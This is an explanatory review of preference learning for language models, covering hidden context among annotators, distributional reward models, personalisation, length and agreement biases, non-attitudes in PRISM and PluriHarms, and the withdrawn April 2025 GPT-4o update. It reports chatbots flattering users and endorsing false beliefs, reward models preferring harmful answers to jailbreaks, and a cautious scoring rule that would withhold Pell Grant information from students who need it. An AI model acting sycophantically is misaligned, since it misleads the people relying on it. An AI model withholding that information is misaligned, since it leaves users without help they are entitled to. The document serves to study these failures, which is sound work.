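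Differences between people matter little if their values vary around the average in the same random way for every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in this case, training ranks options by their average value. Otherwise, no method can be sure of recovering that ranking from choices alone, because groups with different averages can make the same choices. Response times could help tell such groups apart, under the assumptions of the drift-diffusion model.

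Real reward models also violate the assumption that each option's score can be set independently, because one network scores every answer. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on which is better, because the same parameters must also fit all the other comparisons.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

Distributional preference learning (DPL) predicts a probability distribution of scores for each answer. A wide distribution suggests that the answer's value depends on something missing from the model's input. Unlike uncertainty from having little data, this spread should remain even with unlimited comparisons.

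The mean-and-variance version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and assumes a normal distribution. The chance that people prefer A to B is the chance that a random score for A exceeds a random score for B:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The categorical version gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. It then adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which A's score is higher, counting ties at half weight. Training minimises the cross-entropy in both versions.

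To measure hidden context across a whole data set, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within each distribution)

A low r² means that hidden context accounts for much of the variation in scores.

The spread also allows cautious scoring, which rates an answer by a low percentile of its distribution instead of its mean. Suppose a harmful but helpful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer ranks higher by mean, but its first percentile is about −1.5, compared with −0.2 for the refusal, so cautious scoring ranks the refusal higher.

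Caution can go wrong when disagreement comes from a minority who benefit greatly. Suppose information about the Pell Grant lowers utility by 0.1 for 80% of users and raises it by 5 for the other 20%. The mean is 0.92 and the standard deviation is 2.04. A normal distribution with these values has its first percentile at about −3.8, although nobody loses more than 0.1. A cautious assistant using the mean-and-variance version would therefore avoid the information that low-income students need. The categorical version is less prone to this mistake because it can represent a lopsided distribution.

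### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data set of conversations with an AI assistant. Annotators had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. Most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a reward model could infer the criterion from the prompt. To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. When it used the original criterion, its labels matched the human labels 63% of the time.

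They trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. They also measured how often each model picked the answer that people had found more helpful on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
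|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, scored cautiously | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring with the categorical version cut the number of harmful answers preferred from 47 to 25 of the 187 pairs, with a small loss in helpfulness. Without caution, both versions of DPL did worse than ordinary training. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these scores, so the results show only which answers the reward models preferred.

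As expected, r² was also lowest on the combined data. The mean-and-variance version gave 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. But an r² value is hard to interpret without something to compare it with, since 0.53 came from mixed criteria in the mean-and-variance version and from a single criterion in the categorical version.

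*Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk about the method, presents detecting hidden context as its main use. High variance is then a reason to examine the data more closely and perhaps record more about how people made their judgements.

### Disagreement between real annotators

The HH-RLHF test had two known criteria, and GPT-3.5 supplied many of the labels. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined ordinary disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the data sets from the RGPO study. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

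The researchers read samples of these pairs to find the causes, and a pair could have more than one. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the answers, such as factual mistakes, were a factor in 14% and 24%, and unclear prompts in about a fifth of each sample. One unclear prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what such a server does, while the other responded as the server and waited for a command.

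The original mean-and-variance version did poorly on this data. On MultiPref, it predicted annotators' choices only 53% of the time, compared with 66% for an ordinary reward model trained on majority votes. It was also weak at detecting disagreement. Given one strongly contested pair and one other pair, it rated the contested pair as more divisive 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

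Zhang and colleagues' revised version also learned from ties and from whether a preference was slight or strong, and it allowed for people giving similar scores to similar answers. These changes raised the figures to 66% and 62%, which suggests that DPL struggled partly because the labels recorded only the preferred answer.

### What the spread can't distinguish

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, showed that anonymous choices reveal little about why people disagree. A 50–50 split could come from people choosing at random, from two fixed camps, or from people who have no preference but must choose anyway. If every pair in a data set split this way, DPL would receive the same data in all three cases, so its estimate of the spread couldn't be used to distinguish them.

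Researchers could separate them by asking the same person the same question again and by letting people decline to choose.

| Cause of the split | Two different people disagree | The same person changes their answer | People decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal, fixed camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan and colleagues proved that you can measure how much people's preferences persistently differ by taking the rate at which two people disagree, subtracting the rate at which one person changes their own answer, and doubling the result. If those rates are 45% and 30%, the measure is 0.3. It would be 1 if people were split into two equal camps with fixed, opposing preferences.

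The calculation assumes that only a person's underlying preference links their first and second answers. But people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make random choices look like settled views. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on artificial data.

### Reward models for groups and individuals

If a data set records who gave each label, developers can fit several reward models. The usual approach, according to Halpern and colleagues, is to sort annotators by demographics or choice patterns and fit a model to each group. In the A, B, C example, one model for the 55% and one for the 45% would reproduce every win rate exactly, which no single set of scores can do.

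Training a separate model for every person would need far too much data, so most methods assume that people's tastes are different mixtures of the same few components. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses one such method, LoRe, which learns a small set of scoring functions shared by all annotators and a set of weights for each annotator. An annotator's reward for an answer is the weighted sum of the answer's scores.

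Suppose one scoring function gives higher scores for detail and another for plain language. A technical answer scores 2 for detail and 0 for plain language, and a simple answer scores 0.5 and 1.5. Someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 values the technical answer at 1.6 and the simple one at 0.7. With the weights reversed, the values are 0.4 and 1.3. Once the method has learned the scoring functions, a few comparisons may be enough to estimate a new user's weights.

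LoRe doesn't allow negative weights. If no scoring function penalises detail, someone who dislikes it can only have a weight of zero on the function that favours it, so the model will treat them as indifferent.

Other methods differ mainly in how they find out what a user wants. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) infers a hidden variable for each user and can choose questions that reveal it faster. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Mahbub et al., 2026) describes PReF, which combines well-chosen questions with a shared set of reward components much like LoRe's.

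*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes a way to use personal reward models that takes fewer resources than giving each user a personal chatbot. One shared language model writes several answers, and the user's reward model picks the best.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight personalisation methods on three data sets. When users strongly disagreed, the gap in performance between methods reached 36%. Personalisation also sometimes made models less safe, by up to 20% on their measure. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) adds a test that gives reward models a user's history and stated preferences, which an earlier benchmark had left out of its scoring.

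### One shared model or several

Using several models helps most when people want incompatible things. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third have the opposite preference, and the rest value a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The best single length averages 1.33, while giving everyone their favourite averages 3. Ordinary training narrowly favours medium summaries, which average only 1.

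But a system may not know who is using it, and Shirali and colleagues argue that a shared standard of truth or safety can matter more than individual taste. They favour training a single model to maximise average reward. Anonymous labels aren't enough to identify that average, but they found that two labels from the same person allow an approximate correction to DPO.

Other proposals for a single model use different ideas of fairness. Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues describe, looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a majority of comparisons. It would choose A in the three-option example and X over Y in the earlier one, despite Y's higher average value. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* looks for policies that can't be made better for one group without becoming worse for another. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims to represent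 groups in proportion to their size.

Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce views they already hold. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) answers such objections by proposing that the same safety rules apply to everyone and that the system adapt only within them. This seems sensible when the preference is about the length of a summary, but people also disagree about where the limits should be. Safety was a cause of disagreement in 16% of the MultiPref sample.

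Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that how developers should treat disagreement between annotators depends on why they are asking them. If annotators are standing in for the company's own judgement, disagreement is noise, and the company can overrule them. If they are providing evidence about a fact, developers should give more weight to people with relevant knowledge. If they are speaking for the public, developers should choose a representative sample and shouldn't expect its members to agree.

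Coyne recommends separating these roles within one system. Developers could let users choose the length of answers, have experts check medical claims, and ask a representative panel what the chatbot should refuse to do. They would have to collect each judgement separately, because an annotator who simply picks the better answer combines all three into one label.

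## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: feedback that favours flattery

Annotators with different tastes train a reward model towards different preferences. If most of them share a bias, the model learns that bias, which can't be identified as a bias from the labels alone. The best-known example is a preference for agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy.

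### The update and its withdrawal

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI judged this behaviour serious enough to change the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

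OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose a frank answer earns 0.7 more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's reward by 0.3. The frank answer still leads by 0.4 after any one change, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training starts to favour flattery.

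OpenAI suspects something like this happened, but calls this an early assessment. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither statement reports retraining the model without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from that data.

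OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the release tests measured. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to training. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

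Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems could now block a launch even when its metrics looked good. It promised to take hands-on testing more seriously and planned an optional trial phase for some releases. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but did not explain how it would measure it.

### Why more ratings don't help

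More labels average out independent errors, but not a bias that most people share, as in the Linda problem. Suppose 55% of people prefer a flattering answer to a frank one that is just as good. With 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 45% to 65%, so the learner can't reliably infer which answer people favour. With 10,000, it runs from 54% to 56%, so the extra data lead the learner to conclude with high confidence that the flattering answer is better.

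Training then magnifies the preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out by how much, assuming that training finds the best trade-off between reward and drift from the original model. For a choice between one flattering and one frank answer, their result simplifies to

new odds of flattery = old odds × exp(k × reward lead of the flattering answer)

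Here k is the optimisation pressure, which rises as the penalty on drift weakens. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 55–45 preference for the flattering answer gives it a lead of 0.2. If the original model gives the flattering answer 20% of the time, the trained model gives it 23% of the time at k = 1, 65% at k = 10 and 93% at k = 20.

The result also depends on how often the model flatters to begin with. A model that flatters only 0.1% of the time would reach 0.7% at k = 10. Shapira and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their general formula, in which a model that is confident of the facts whatever the user thinks has little sycophancy to amplify.

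Under weak optimisation, sycophancy can also fall even when agreement wins most comparisons, because the average reward determines the direction of change. Suppose an agreeing answer beats nine out of ten possible corrections 60% of the time, but beats the tenth, which is excellent, only 1% of the time. It wins 54% of comparisons overall. But on the logarithmic scale that the Bradley–Terry model uses, the one heavy defeat outweighs the nine narrow wins, so the average reward is 0.09 higher for corrections.

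Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a language model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

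They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the 55–45 example, a penalty of 0.2 would return flattery to its original 20%. They proved that the right penalty keeps sycophancy from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement and someone who knows that the user's belief is false.

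### The evidence that people reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), the first large analysis, appeared well before the GPT-4o incident. Sharma, Tong and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer people chose. A single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but people also favoured truthful answers.

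"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" compared answers that endorsed 266 common misconceptions with answers that corrected them. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, scored the endorsement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher in 45% of cases. People also preferred the correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

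That second experiment is better evidence about persuasion than about flattery. The annotators didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so the endorsements didn't flatter them. They also couldn't check facts, and Sharma and colleagues had picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts at each endorsement.

Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against the Claude 2 reward model, but using that reward model to pick the best of several answers reduced others. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so human comparisons can't have been its only source.

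*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how people rate answers about their own conduct. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Across the experiments, people rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats, people who received approving replies also rated themselves 13% more likely to come back with similar questions.

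Each participant saw only one kind of reply and rated it by itself, which is closer to pressing a thumbs-up button than to comparing two answers. However, Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition. The difference may therefore partly reflect a dislike of being told off, and it doesn't show how flattery would fare against balanced advice.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the most detailed check of preference data. They pointed out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, and used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The data came from HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers; and Community Alignment, whose annotators come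 from five countries.

The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

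In all three sets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Where they differed, much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user made an invalid moral claim, while Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred pushback.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators have no general taste for flattery. That seems fair, but it doesn't make the data safe to train on. If annotators prefer agreement when users are right, a reward model trained on their labels may learn to reward agreement in general, and optimisation can amplify a small preference for agreement into a large one. The researchers examined only the labels and did not train a model on them.

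*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because the fault lies in the structure of the signal. This is convincing for more data of the same kind. But the Community Alignment data set shows almost no overall lean towards agreement, so it probably matters who the annotators are, which answers they see and what they are asked.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness penalised answers that challenged the user's position. The researchers trained the small model Llama 3.2 3B on each set of instructions and on a version that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the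 average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% with the original instructions and 36.9% with the opposite versions. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to cause trouble, whereas 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

### Length: modelling a bias that has a name

People, and language models acting as judges, also tend to prefer longer answers. Length is easier to deal with than flattery because anyone can count words. The usual approach gives it a separate term in the feedback model:

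log-odds that A is preferred = quality lead of A + g × extra words in A

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of choosing A and the probability of choosing B, and g is the amount each extra word adds to them, which the learner estimates from the data. Suppose A is worse than B by 0.5 but is 200 words longer, and g is 0.005. Length then adds 1.0, so the log-odds are +0.5 and 62% of people prefer A. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.5 and 38% prefer A.

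*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies this idea to the benchmark used in the RGPO study, in which a language model judges each system's answers against a baseline's. The method estimates how the judge's choices depend on length, then calculates what the win rate would be if both systems' answers were equally long.

This works only if the data contain enough variation. If a system's answers are always 200 words longer than the baseline's, a total of +0.5 could mean they are worse by 0.5 and gain 1.0 from length, or they are better by 0.5 and length makes no difference. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, so its adjusted scores can be wrong. It suggests prompting such a system to give some shorter and some longer answers.

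Developers can make the same separation inside a reward model. *ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, using a loss designed to put the effect of length in one and quality in the other. Both outputs help predict people's choices during training. The developers then discard the length output and train the language model on the quality output alone, so the language model no longer earns reward just for writing more.

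*RM-Bench* (2024) offers some evidence that this is worth doing. It measured how often reward models preferred a concise good answer to a wordy bad one. Language models trained with the reward models that did so more often relied less on length to win comparisons. This is a correlation across reward models, which may also have differed in other ways.

### Searching for biases nobody has named

A length term is possible because somebody suspected length. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, look for biases without a list of suspects. Their method has three steps:

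1. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. Then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using only a few features from a fixed set. Here the set has 32 features, and about four are active in a typical pair.
2. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong and ask it to describe what distinguishes the answers. A second language model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if its judgements match the feature's values better than chance.
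3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts people's choices from each feature, with a separate term for the difference in length. The result is the change in an answer's win rate when it has the feature, with length held constant.

The researchers applied this to seven data sets. On average, the features achieved about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. The table shows some of their findings.

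| Data set | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Many of the refusals in Chatbot Arena were appropriate responses to harmful requests, but voters chose the unsafe alternative. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the clearest examples and trained a reward model on the relabelled data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its other scores hardly changed.

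The sustainability result shows why a feature's description should not be taken at face value. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. The result therefore need not reflect hostility to environmental concerns, and three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant.

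The method is seriously limited in detecting sycophancy because it builds its features from the answers alone, without the prompts. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The method might therefore detect a preference for answers beginning "you're right", but not whether the user was right. It also can't detect a preference for something that never differs between the two answers in a pair.

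### What if people want longer or warmer answers?

These methods may remove some real quality, because a longer answer often contains more detail and people may choose it for that reason. In the example above, suppose useful detail accounts for 0.4 of the 1.0 that length adds, and merely looking thorough accounts for the other 0.6. The true difference in quality is then −0.1, and 48% of people should prefer the longer answer. Keeping the full effect of length gives 62% and removing it entirely gives 38%, so both are wrong. People's choices reflect only the total effect, so researchers can't determine the split from them. They could estimate it by adding padding to some answers and real information to others.

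People also differ in what they like. Most Community Alignment annotators preferred bulleted lists, but Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. They suggest personalising harmless features such as layout, but not political ones. Correcting the preference for lists as if it were a bias would suit that 18% but give the majority a layout they like less.

There is direct evidence that warmth can be separated from agreement. In one of the two experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied both the tone and the verdict of the reply. A warm, informal tone had no significant effect on how people rated the reply's quality, while approval did. Developers can therefore make a chatbot more willing to disagree without making it cold.

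Agreement is harder to judge because people clearly like it, but after approving replies they were 10–28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and more convinced that they had been right. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gives some reason to call this effect harmful. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. A rating given at the end of a conversation can't show whether the agreement did harm, so it would help to ask people again once they know how the advice turned out.

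### How recent models score

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to get them to agree when they shouldn't. The failure rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, which newer models have since replaced. The average failure rate was 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when they seemed open to it.

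The researchers then placed a one-paragraph description of the user before the message, as a chatbot with memory might. Every model became more sycophantic, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model OpenAI had to withdraw. A description of somebody else made little difference, and the effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the description from the message. This lends some support to OpenAI's suspicion about memory. However, the users were invented and the messages were written to provoke failures, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

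## PRISM and PluriHarms: ratings without a settled preference

All the feedback models described so far assume that some judgement lies behind each signal, even if the signal is late, mistaken or biased, as when a rater prefers flattery. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some ratings have no preference behind them. An annotator with no view about an answer still has to move the slider, and the reward model treats the result like any other rating.

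### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four categories. The examples below come from PRISM, a data set in which people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. In each example, one person gave different scores to the same answer.

| Category | What lies behind the rating | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
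| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | A problem with the task, such as careless reading | An answer that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a settled one | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

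The answer about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive, so the score may depend on which the person noticed first. No similar explanation comes to mind for the greeting.

Ghafouri and colleagues would treat each category differently, by excluding or downweighting non-attitudes, asking about constructed preferences more carefully, repairing the task that produces artefacts, and training on genuine preferences. Methods that estimate annotators' reliability don't make these distinctions. If nobody has a preference, RGPO, the method by Huang and colleagues, can at best classify the pair as a tie.

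### Evidence from surveys and psychology

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. He reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated on several issues, apparently because many of them had no stable opinion. Later survey researchers found that people without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that adding an "I don't know" option can change the results greatly.

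Psychologists have also found that how a question is asked can affect the preference people express. In preference reversals, people choose one option over another but give the rejected option a higher value on a numerical scale. A comparison and a rating from the same person could therefore train a reward model to rank the same two options in opposite orders. In framing effects, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. The order of the options can also change people's choices.

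Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are more concerned about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where annotators may never have considered the question before.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. People used a slider to rate up to four models' answers to their opening message. The conversation then continued with the model they had rated highest, which gave two answers to each later message. The slider didn't show the score, so that people would not anchor on earlier scores. Kirk and colleagues acknowledged that rating on such a scale is demanding and makes people's scores noisier.

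Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-duplicate items rated by the same person and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found 136 such gaps in 683 pairs, or 20%. Only 44 of the 136 pairs had the same message, answer and model in both items. They read these 44 and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

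These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers examined only inconsistent ratings. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but the type of content was one of the factors they considered.

People also probably did not always give the two scores on separate occasions. PRISM's later turns showed two answers from the same model, and these could be identical. One of the repeated messages was "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", which few people would type in two conversations. Someone who sees the same answer twice might move one slider and ignore the other. Four of the nine published PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50, which would fit this explanation if the slider started in the middle. The different scores in these cases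 would then come from the interface rather than from a change of opinion over time.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to 56% of the similar pairs they rated. This figure appears to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs with matching prompts. Since PRISM asked people to rate several answers to the same prompt, many of these conflicts may show only that the annotator liked one answer better than another.

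### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The prompts ranged from harmless to clearly dangerous, with most in between. No prompt was repeated exactly, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs equivalent in meaning and decided which prompt was more harmful in each of the other four.

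On the equivalent pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. On the other pairs, 7.9% of ratings went the wrong way by more than 15 points. For example, someone rated a description of children tormenting a cat at 100 and a more graphic version at 6.

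This is better evidence of sensitivity to wording, but it comes from very few prompts, and one researcher decided which were equivalent. Some people may have seen a real difference between "rapidly increase reactivity" and "maximize reactor power output". Ghafouri and colleagues also found a significant shift in one of two reworded pairs, but their survey had only 15 participants.

### What filtering removes

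To find out whether inconsistency affects the overall results, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person and each theme, such as child harm or privacy:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of their ratings

The random sets contain as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.

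People with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful than the others did. The correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that because inconsistency is associated with more lenient judgements, it isn't random noise around a shared view.

They then simulated small annotation projects by repeatedly drawing five people for each prompt and taking the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everybody, drawing only from the more consistent group flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent group flipped it on 11.

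Ghafouri and colleagues say in their summary that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by over 13 points. Their detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 18.6% matches the total of two sets of flips, 28 of 150 prompts, but only 17 of those flips (11% of prompts) came from removing the less consistent annotators. The 13 points are the difference between the mean ratings of the more and less consistent groups. If the groups are the same size, removing one moves the overall mean by half that difference, or about 6.6 points. Some close majority labels would also flip if half the annotators were removed at random, and the paper gives no such comparison.

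The filter can also remove careful raters, because the ratio compares ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same one. Suppose two people's ratings each have a variance of 900 across random sets, and a theme contains five prompts that run from mild to severe. One person rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and the other 85, 90, 90, 95 and 100. Their ratios are 1.1 and 0.04. The first person would look almost random, although they distinguished the prompts more clearly.

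In a statistical model fitted by Ghafouri and colleagues, differences between themes accounted for about half of the ratio's variance, while differences between annotators accounted for only about 11%. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variance, so the filter may not remove any particular group. It would still remove lenient judgements, which can reflect real differences in values. Li and colleagues found that people who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower harm ratings.

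People's individual ratings also appear to contain useful information. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts, its predictions for the other 50 were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when given the group's average ratings. Some of this improvement may come from learning whether a person tends to use the high or low end of the scale. But if most ratings were non-attitudes, a person's past ratings would be much less help in predicting the rest.

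Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce better reward models.

### Can inconsistency be a weak preference?

One reply is that random variation in choices is useful information. If someone chooses A over B 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a modest lead, which is a reasonable way to represent a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, but object that such a model can't distinguish them from non-attitudes or from choices that depend on wording or order.

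In comparisons, non-attitudes may do limited harm. People who choose at random split 50–50, and the model correctly treats them as indifferent. If 60% of annotators choose A nine times out of ten and the other 40% choose at random, A wins 74% of comparisons. With β = 1, A's lead in inferred reward shrinks from 2.2 to 1.0, but A still ranks first. Non-attitudes are more of a problem in ratings because no particular score means "no opinion". The three scores for the greeting average 53, which the reward model would treat as the score of a mediocre answer.

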